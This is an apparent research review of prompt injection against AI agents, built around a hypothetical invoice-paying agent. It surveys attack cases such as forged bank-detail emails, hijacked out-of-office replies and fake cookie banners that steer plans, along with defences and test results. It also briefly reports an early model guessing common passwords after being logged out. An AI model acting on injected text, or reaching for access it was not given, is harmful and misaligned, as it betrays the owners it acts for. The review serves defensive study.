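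On this view, some risk remains whatever product a company buys. David C therefore tells designers to assume the worst case, that an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. In the case of the invoice agent, the attacker could read the company's mail, change suppliers' bank account details and queue payments. Ordinary code should limit what those tools can do. A log of failed tool calls may also reveal an attacker who is still testing an attack. If the company can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

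The post is more tentative than the word "inherently" suggests. David C sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection properly, and gives a reason for this but doesn't prove it. The advice would still apply if someone solved the problem in 2030, because a company that wants an agent to pay invoices this year needs evidence that attacks currently succeed rarely enough for the sums involved.

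### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described the problem as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people. OpenAI had trained a model to attack Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. In one attack the model found, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

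Google's position is similar. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a technical problem that you "solve" and move on from. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it said that its improved safeguards had cut an adaptive attacker's success rate to 1.4%, but that no browser agent was immune.

The companies are more hopeful than David C about what better models will achieve. Anthropic aims for agents that can do high-value tasks without significant risk from injection. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist manipulation better than a person would, but notes that using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost. Both companies sell agents, so they have a reason to be optimistic, but they also have test results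 that David C lacked.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results from professional testers who attacked browser agents in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The table shows the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, for models that reasoned before acting. The safeguards were a detector that inspects tool results for injected instructions and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

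| Model | Scenarios breached without safeguards | Scenarios breached with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 | 1 |

Opus 5's zero failures in 129 scenarios, the basis for The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, reflect both the model and its safeguards. Mythos 5 also had zero failures with the safeguards, but it failed in more than half the scenarios without them. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, a system with a 2.3% failure rate would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). In a separate coding test, where the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario and only the detector was on, Opus 5 failed in 4 of 40 scenarios.

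The table also suggests that intelligence alone doesn't make a model resistant. Mythos 5 is more powerful than Sonnet 5, yet attackers breached it in about eight times as many scenarios. Resistance seems to depend at least as much on how a company trains a model as on its intelligence. Resistance is still improving, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, reports another gain against indirect injection.

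The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams. It argues that the comparison shifts responsibility to users, because people can learn to spot a scam but only OpenAI can fix its model. This objection has some force against the December post, which advised users to stay logged out where possible and to avoid broad requests. It has less force against OpenAI's later post, which compares the agent to a customer-service worker whose employer caps the refunds each worker can give. The employer sets that cap because it expects customers to mislead its staff sometimes. However, a con artist usually has to deceive staff one at a time, while one hostile web page can mislead every agent that reads it.

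It seems reasonable to assume that hostile text will occasionally control the invoice agent's next tool call, and to use the attack success rate to estimate how often. Even a low rate doesn't justify giving the agent a tool whose worst use would ruin the company.

### Is it a confused deputy?

People who agree on all this still disagree about what to call it, and each name suggests a different repair. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, reserve "confused deputy" for a case in which the user lacks permission:

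(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

R is the set of permissions, each pairing someone with a resource they may use. The problem occurs when an authenticated user asks for something they don't have permission to use, and the agent, which does have permission, gets it for them. For example, an employee who can't open the personnel database might ask an agent for everyone's salary.

Suppose a warehouse worker is allowed to chat with the invoice agent but not to authorise payments, and asks it to pay a friend's bill. The fix is to have ordinary code check the worker's permissions as well as the agent's before the payment goes out. Meta's Instagram assistant needed a similar fix.

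Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection by a separate condition:

source ∉ S and H(action, history, goal) = 0

An injection has occurred when text from an unauthenticated source causes an action that doesn't serve the user's goal. The second condition is needed because a user may want the agent to follow unauthenticated text. For example, a recipe website is unauthenticated, but a user who asks an agent to follow the recipe wants it to use the oven temperature given there.

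Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the mail, and an email causes the agent to send the supplier list to a stranger. Checking the owner's permissions wouldn't prevent this, because the owner is allowed to send that list to anyone. A fix must tie each action to the owner's request or keep the email from influencing the tool call. Siu and colleagues describe H as an "oracle", an ideal that real software can only approximate. They need another oracle to trace an action back to the text that caused it, which they consider an open problem.

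The forged notice of new bank details fits neither condition well. The owner asked the agent to pay invoices, and whether this payment serves that goal depends on whether the notice is true. The framework is inconsistent about such cases. Siu and colleagues give the example of a recipe website that tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment cards to use. They call this a violation, even though the purchase serves the user's goal. But under their combined formula for security, an instruction from any source is acceptable if the resulting action serves the goal, so the same purchase would pass that part of the test. The thief's payment would pass too, unless H somehow reflected the fact that the account was false. The remedy is to check the new bank details with the supplier.

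OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes every prompt injection as social engineering, a term that fits the forged notice best. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) uses the term "goal-hijacking", which fits the stolen supplier list because the agent abandons the summary to do what the stranger wants. David C also applies "confused deputy" to injected content, because a privileged program acts for a less privileged attacker. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) classes injection as a threat to an agent's reasoning and confused-deputy attacks as a threat to its actions, although one email can threaten both.

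Specialists in capability security have debated a similar case that doesn't involve AI. In *Is this a confused deputy?*, Karp (2025) described Alice asking Bob's service which of her files to update, and Bob maliciously naming the wrong one. Karp thought this had the essence of Hardy's problem, because one party names a file and another writes to it. Gernot Heiser called Bob a "malicious trustee" instead, since Alice had chosen to rely on him. Another participant thought that Alice was responsible for checking the advice she had asked for. An agent that takes an account number from an invoice is in Alice's position.

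Confused authority is the failure to tell which principal is behind an instruction. It covers the cases of the supplier list and probably the forged notice, but not that of the warehouse worker, whom the agent may identify correctly. The company needs all three repairs, but the name "confused deputy" could lead a developer to add only the permission lookup, the easiest of the three, and think the problem is solved.

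### The model as an untrusted planner

One practical rule is to let the model propose actions while other parts of the system decide whether to carry them out. Parker describes how Google applied this rule to the agent in Chrome. The main model reads web pages and is therefore "inherently vulnerable" to injection. A second model, the critic, receives a description of each proposed action but no unfiltered web content, and vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. Another component limits which websites the agent can use for the task, and the agent is supposed to get the user's permission before making a purchase.

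With the invoice agent, such a critic would probably veto sending the supplier list to a stranger during a summary task. It would help much less against the forged notice, because the proposed action would be a payment to a known supplier, as the owner asked, and the account number would come from the planner that had just read the notice.

The critic could also block legitimate work. When a supplier writes that an earlier invoice had the wrong total, the agent should cancel the queued payment. A critic that can't read the supplier's message sees only that the owner asked for payments and the agent is trying to cancel one. Letting the critic read such messages would solve this, but would also expose it to text from attackers.

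### Privileges that drop to the author's

David C recommends a stricter rule, which came from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. If the agent has read text from several people, the natural extension is that it may do only what all of them may do:

allowed actions = P(owner) ∩ P(author 1) ∩ P(author 2) ∩ …

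P(x) is the set of actions x may take. This check is like the permission lookup for the warehouse worker, but it also looks up the permissions of whoever wrote the email. It prevents both the theft of the supplier list and the thief's payment, because a stranger may not read the list or move the company's money.

But honest suppliers can't move the company's money either, so the agent loses the ability to pay as soon as it opens its first invoice. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit" what agents can do. The agent could still do what a supplier could do through an ordinary web form, such as submit an invoice for a clerk to approve. That would save some typing, but the company wanted the agent to do much more.

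The rule can also fail to stop a theft. If suppliers may change their own bank details, a thief who has taken over a supplier's mailbox has that permission too, and so does the agent after reading the thief's email. The software must also identify who wrote each piece of text. When a colleague forwards a stranger's message, a system that checks only the sender will give the stranger's words the colleague's privileges.

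### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025 Willison named the combination he blamed for EchoLeak the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can leak the data, and removing any one of them prevents the leak. The rule is deservedly popular because a developer can apply it by looking at a list of tools.

The invoice agent has all three. If the company took away its tool for sending mail, the agent could no longer email the supplier list to anyone. It could still pay the thief, since that theft doesn't require private data to leave the company. The rule also forbids some harmless messages, such as a reply asking a supplier for a missing order number.

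In OpenAI's source-and-sink analysis, a source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink is an ability that is dangerous in the wrong context. A stranger's email is a source and a payment tool is a sink, even if no secret is involved. Nearly every useful agent has both, so the designer still has to judge which sinks matter.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, widens the trifecta in a similar way. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

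- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes something or communicates externally.

If a job needs all three, the agent shouldn't work unsupervised. A person has to approve its actions, or the system needs some other reliable check.

A payment changes something, so this rule covers the thief's payment, which the trifecta doesn't. The invoice agent reads strangers' mail and can make payments, and it uses that authority, so under the rule it needs supervision. Supervision makes sense for a change of bank account, but it is excessive for a £12 invoice that matches an order and goes to an account the company has used for years, unless an automatic match counts as a reliable check.

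The phrase "within one session" leaves a gap. Suppose one session reads the invoices and writes the account numbers to a file, without access to anything sensitive. A second session reads the file and makes the payments, but never opens an email. Each session has only two of the properties, yet the thief's account number passes from the first to the second. The company can close this gap by treating the file as untrusted input, but the second session then has all three properties and needs supervision.

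### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, also treats injection as unsolved. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP called it an "unresolved problem" in June. In December 2025 OWASP had published a top ten for agentic applications. It is a checklist of what can go wrong, so it forbids nothing by itself. For the invoice agent, it might produce these entries:

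| OWASP category | Possible failure in the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An email turns a summary into an errand for a stranger |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent cancels a batch of valid payments |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A warehouse worker gets a payment through the agent |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside developer changes a tool's description |
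| Unexpected code execution | None, unless the agent can run programs |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false bank account stays in the agent's notes |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | A helper agent accepts a forged request |
| Cascading failures | One wrong supplier record affects every later payment |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | The owner approves a payment because the agent's explanation sounds convincing |
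| Rogue agents | The agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it |

An agent can also misuse authority with no attacker present. During an evaluation, an early version of Opus 5, accidentally logged out of a service, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

The list separates the warehouse worker from the hostile email, as Siu and colleagues do. It is less helpful with the forged notice, which could count as goal hijack because it steers the agent's decision, or as tool misuse because the payment tool sends money to a thief. A developer who calls it goal hijack may look for suspicious instructions and find none, while one who calls it tool misuse is more likely to check the account number.

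Some entries will waste a small company's time if its agent has no helpers and can't run code. The list also has no category for a dishonest supplier who bills for goods that never arrived. Such a supplier isn't attacking the agent, and the company needs to check the bills against delivery records, as it would with a human clerk.

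## Can authority be enforced outside the model?

A company that expects hostile email to occasionally take control of its model can still set limits in the ordinary software around the model. ScopeGate does this with a list of approved accounts. Other designs restrict what the model reads before it chooses its calls, or record where each value in a call came from.

### CaMeL on the invoice task

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, gives planning and reading to separate models, a division that Willison had proposed in 2023. The parts work together as described by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*. For the invoice task, the steps might look like this:

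1. The owner asks for yesterday's invoices to be paid. The planning model receives this request and the tool descriptions, but no emails. It writes a short program: find yesterday's invoices, get the supplier number, invoice number and amount from each, look up the supplier, and queue a payment to the account on record.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
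3. When the program needs something from an email, the interpreter gives the text to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and returns values in a fixed form, such as a number for the amount. The planner never sees them.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and keeps track of those labels when the program combines values.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

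Even if the forged notice of new bank details fools the quarantined model, that model can return only two reference numbers and an amount. The program also has no call that updates a supplier's account, so the payment goes to the account on record. If the planner had instead written a program that takes the account number from the invoice, the thief's number would reach the payment call, but its label would show that it came from an email, and a policy could block the payment.

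None of this requires a model to recognise hostile text, because an email can't add a call to the program, however well it is worded.

### CaMeL's successors

CaMeL failed every AgentDyn task because the models were old and the tasks suited it poorly. The more recent *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents in which a coordinator hands work to specialists. On 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Developers also had to document exactly what every tool returns, because the planner has to write the code that handles a tool's output before the tool runs.

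The team measured security on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and set-up:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
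| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted these fixed attacks without added protection, although the adaptive search by Chen and colleagues sometimes succeeded against it. The main reason to use CaMeL with a new model is its guarantee, which tests against fixed attacks can't demonstrate.

The few remaining successful attacks under ordinary CaMeL all happened where one agent passed work to another. In one demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague, and the applicant database contains a hostile instruction. The database agent and the coordinator both treat the instruction as data and keep to their plans. The coordinator then includes the summary in its message to a third agent that sends notifications. That agent's planner treats the whole message as its user's request, so the agent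 emails the applicants' details to an outsider as well as the colleague.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if agents can include tool results in their messages to each other, and any tool returns untrusted text, then some request will let that text shape another agent's plan. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction, which the next planner reads, and a set of values, which that planner can use but not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result. This lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

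CaMeL checks its policies during the run, so it can reach a forbidden step after doing most of the job. Nikolaou and colleagues check the program before it runs. Their software turns the program into a diagram of every path the run could take, tests the rules on each path, and returns any that break a rule to the planner for a rewrite. One rule says that if the agent sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. This rule is sensible for a personal bank transfer but would block every invoice payment, because the amount always comes from the supplier's email. The company would have to apply the rule only to the recipient and check the amount another way, for example against the order.

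### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, which security researchers developed long before language models. In the simplest version, described in *Flowsh* (2026), data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and combining them gives untrusted data:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

A second label lists who may read the data. The software can then check each outgoing message against a rule. For example, a message may go out if every recipient is an allowed reader, or if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it. Under this rule, the owner can have the supplier list sent to a new auditor who isn't yet an allowed reader, but the software refuses to send the same message if a stranger's email could have prompted it.

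These labels have the same problem as hardware tags. Once the invoice agent's planner has read one email, everything it writes is labelled untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the general problem "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels stop being useful.

Microsoft's Fides, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, deals with this by hiding untrusted tool results from the planner. Its planner produces one action at a time, whereas CaMeL's produces a complete program.

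Labels can also reduce the need for human intervention. In AgentDojo tests reported in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents with information-flow control needed human intervention 1.5 to 2.6 times less often than a basic agent without it, and completed the same share of tasks. A system with no labels has to ask about every risky action, including those that no outside text could have influenced. However, labels may slow the agent down. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that methods based on hidden variables or repeated runs add substantial overhead, making them less practical for agents that must respond quickly.

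### Six ways to restrict an agent

A developer can use CaMeL's main idea without adopting all of CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns that share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | What it stops | What an attacker might still do |
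|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed menu and never sees the results | A tool result prompting another call | Send a false invoice that the fixed code accepts |
| Plan, then execute: the model lists its calls before reading anything | Outside text adding a call to the list | Change the contents of a planned call, such as an amount |
| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | One document affecting how the agent treats another | Get a false invoice counted as genuine |
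| Dual model: a planner with tools never reads outside text, and a reader has no tools | The reader's text giving the planner instructions | Supply a false value that the planner passes on unseen |
| Code, then execute: the planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Outside text adding steps to the program | Supply false values to the program |
| Context minimisation: the software removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | The user's wording influencing the final answer | Influence the query itself |

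The first five patterns depend on the request being trustworthy. If the owner pastes a stranger's text into it, the planner treats that text as part of the request.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with a task similar to the invoice agent's, in which an agent must find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. In a careless design, one malicious file could make the agent read and send other files. If a separate model judges each file, a malicious file can at most be mistaken for an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by writing a false invoice.

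"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" argues that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, and it recommends that developers build agents that are deliberately unable to do arbitrary tasks. This restriction seems reasonable for paying invoices, because most invoices need the same few tool calls. It is less attractive to a company that bought the agent to handle whatever arrives in the mailbox.

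### Checking the call instead of the plan

AgentCap, AIRGuard and out-of-band policy enforcement, all from 2026, let the model read incoming content and change its plan, but they check each call it proposes. The figures below come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

| System and test | Who sets the limits | Attacks or violations | Tasks completed | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
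| AgentCap, on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 | The developer | 33.2% → 0% | Down 7.2 points | Under 0.2 ms for each check |
| AIRGuard, on DTAP-150 with GPT-5.4-mini | The user's task and any standing policy | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% | Not reported |
| Out-of-band enforcement, on simulated office systems with four models | The data's owner, then the agent's developer | 57.6% → 0.2% | 79.1% → 60.9% | Not measured |

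*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes AgentCap, software that checks each tool call an agent proposes against a policy. The policy lists each tool's permitted purposes, the calls that must come before it, and the arguments that need a trusted source. AgentCap also records the source of each value. If the invoice agent proposes a payment to an account number that has appeared only in an email, AgentCap blocks the payment. If the number also appears in the owner's request or in records that the developer marked as trusted, and the call passes the other checks, AgentCap issues a signed token. In the sample banking policy, a token lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment.

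With the older GPT-4o, 5.1% of the AgentDojo attacks still worked. Some only needed the agent to write something in its answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used a tool argument the policy didn't restrict, or a source nobody had labelled. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their policies from the benchmark's tool and task descriptions and froze them before testing. They haven't yet tested the policies against attackers who adapt to them.

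AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, and a low score can block legitimate actions. The default starting score is 0.8, which is also the minimum for sending money in the sample policy. A refused call multiplies the score by 0.7, reducing it to 0.56, and each normal action then closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The agent therefore needs 79 normal actions before it can send money again (1 − 0.44 × 0.99⁷⁹ ≈ 0.80). If the company copied those settings, a single email that provoked a forbidden call could stop invoice payments for the rest of the day.

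*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that needs fewer detailed rules. The paper defines "authority confusion" as treating attacker-influenced text as sufficient reason to act. The software works out what the user's task authorises, and later steps can narrow that authority but not widen it. It checks each call's target, its likely effect, the source that prompted it and what the agent has done so far. It can therefore detect a suspicious sequence, such as reading a secret and then contacting an outside server. If a call isn't clearly covered, the software can block it, ask the user, inspect it further or run it in a sandbox.

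Putting AIRGuard's policy in the prompt without enforcing it reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4-mini only from 22% to 17%. Enforcing the policy reduced it much further but also stopped more legitimate work. With two Claude models, the completion rate for harmless tasks fell by 18 percentage points. On another benchmark, 17 of 182 attacks on two GPT models still succeeded, and in 11 of those AIRGuard had failed to classify the decisive action as risky. The weakness of inferring authority from a task is that a person or model must still judge whether an instruction such as "pay yesterday's invoices" covers a particular payment.

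Out-of-band policy enforcement also controls what comes back to the model. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach. Its authors work at Redpanda Data, a software company that has its own production version. The data's owner writes a policy that limits what any agent may do, and a second policy can only tighten those limits for a particular agent. The software can check individual records and fields in both the request and the reply, so it could, for example, remove the bank details from a supplier record before the invoice agent reads it.

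Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work. They counted a violation if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. Written rules in the prompt reduced exact disclosures in answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, down from 55.1%. With the enforcement software added, protected data never reached the model.

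Part of the 18-point fall in completed tasks was intended, because 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something that the policy was meant to refuse or hold for approval. On the five tasks that needed no intervention, agents completed 90% of trials. On the 54 where the software had to restrict the request or the reply, they completed 71.7%, so the restrictions also interfered with some permitted work.

A few secrets leaked without passing through the software. In four trials, an agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the usual form of the company's addresses. Another agent filtered records by a hidden field and learned about its contents from the number of matches. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding the counts or limiting repeated queries, but haven't tested either.

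### False data in a permitted call

Malicious text can still make the quarantined model in CaMeL return the wrong amount. This matters more when the program has many branches, because outside data determines which branch runs. Suppose the planner writes a branch for corrected invoices that cancels an earlier payment when a new invoice replaces the old one. A stranger's email might then trigger that branch and cancel a real supplier's payment, although it still couldn't add a step that the planner hadn't written.

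Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Plans for these agents averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches in AgentDojo. Nearly every plan for a website included a step for handling cookie banners, so the team put a fake cookie banner in an advertisement. The agent clicked through to the attacker's site.

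The team tried two checks, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each click, and then designed attacks to expose the limits of both. They expect any defence against this to be probabilistic, because a click at a given point on the screen has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. The invoice agent is easier to protect because its payment tool always makes a payment, so a policy can require the supplier, account and amount to match an order.

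### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Some jobs can't be planned before the agent has read anything. If the owner asks the agent to do what a supplier's latest email requests, the planner can't write the calls in advance. Foerster and colleagues say CaMeL and Fides both have trouble when the untrusted data contains the steps to follow.

They reply that fewer tasks are like this than it seems. A planner can foresee the usual situations and write a branch for each, even though screens vary endlessly. This way, their version of CaMeL kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks, and improved some small open models by up to 19%. That is better than many people would expect of a planner that can't see the screen, but few buyers would accept losing almost half of an agent's usefulness. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that the loss tends to shrink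 as models improve, and their figures for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 support this.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests relaxing the labels for some sources. A coding agent might be allowed to follow documentation signed by the documentation's maintainer, if a policy authorises the exception and other software still checks each call. The check on each call is essential because, in Leong's experiments, models acted on properly signed records that contained hostile requests.

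### Policies that are wrong or too broad

All of these systems allow whatever their policies permit, even when the policies are wrong. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao state that AgentCap can't compensate for a wrongly trusted source. As with ScopeGate, the supplier records would be a poor source to trust if the invoice agent could edit them.

One tool checks a policy before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy, it found that no agent could ever delete a customer, because one rule required the agent to hold a second permission as well and another rule forbade holding both at once. It can also find combinations of permissions that would let an agent read private data and send it out. It detects contradictions and known dangers, but it can't determine which suppliers the company means to pay. Millstone and colleagues likewise say that their software can't correct a valid policy that sets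 the wrong limit. They leave that to a person who previews the policy's effects.

A strict policy can also block legitimate payments. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a separate authorisation server on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The server blocked all seven payments and other calls that attackers had prompted, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. The invoice agent would meet this problem regularly, because every supplier is a new recipient the first time it is paid.

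### People who approve without reading

Most of these designs send difficult cases to a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are for safe commands, so a high approval rate is expected, but Anthropic also tested whether people notice the dangerous ones.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

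The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most prompts with "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews each call. Even so, a person who misses most dangerous commands is a weak last defence, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to just 943. But the classifier is another learned model, and it let 116 dangerous commands through, so it doesn't offer the kind of guarantee CaMeL does. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

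The more promising approaches are to ask users for approval less often or to ask them a better question. Information-flow control reduces the number of interruptions, and Millstone and colleagues say that a rising number of approvals should lead a company to review its policy. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous, but they do seem to read it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that explicit plans like CaMeL's could make human checks more efficient.

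### Do these designs bring capabilities back?

A capability combines the name of a resource with permission to use it. CaMeL calls its labels "capabilities", but a label records where an account number came from and who may read it, without giving any right to pay that account. The interpreter can call the payment tool with any number, so the company relies on a policy to refuse the wrong ones.

AgentCap's signed tokens are closer to Hardy's idea, because no call reaches a tool without one. They also help when one agent hands work to another, since the second agent's token covers the same action and resource and can't last longer or allow more calls than the first agent's. But the model first names the recipient in ordinary text, and the software then looks up whether to grant a token. In the sample policy, the token covers bank transfers in general and a separate check handles the recipient,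 so the permission is still not tied to a particular recipient when the thief's account number enters.

A payment tool would combine naming an account with the authority to pay it if it accepted only references issued by the supplier records, never a typed account number. A forged notice might mislead the model, but the model couldn't specify the thief's account unless it could edit the records. It would still choose which supplier to pay and how much, which capabilities don't control.

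No major finished product is publicly known to run CaMeL's full design. Chrome comes closest among browsers. Parker says CaMeL partly inspired the critic that reviews the agent's proposed actions, and Google Cloud describes the critic as part of Chrome's "auto browse" feature. But Chrome's planner reads web pages, which CaMeL's planner never does. Ordinary code enforces some of Chrome's other limits. For example, if the model writes a web address, the agent can open it only if it is a known public one, which makes it harder to hide private data in a link.

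Microsoft has gone further with information-flow control. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for developers, now includes Fides. Developers can label content for trust and privacy, and the framework carries the labels through tool calls. Microsoft has also built prototypes for GitHub's Copilot command-line tool that address an attack in which a stranger posts a request on a public project and a coding agent answers it with information from a private one.
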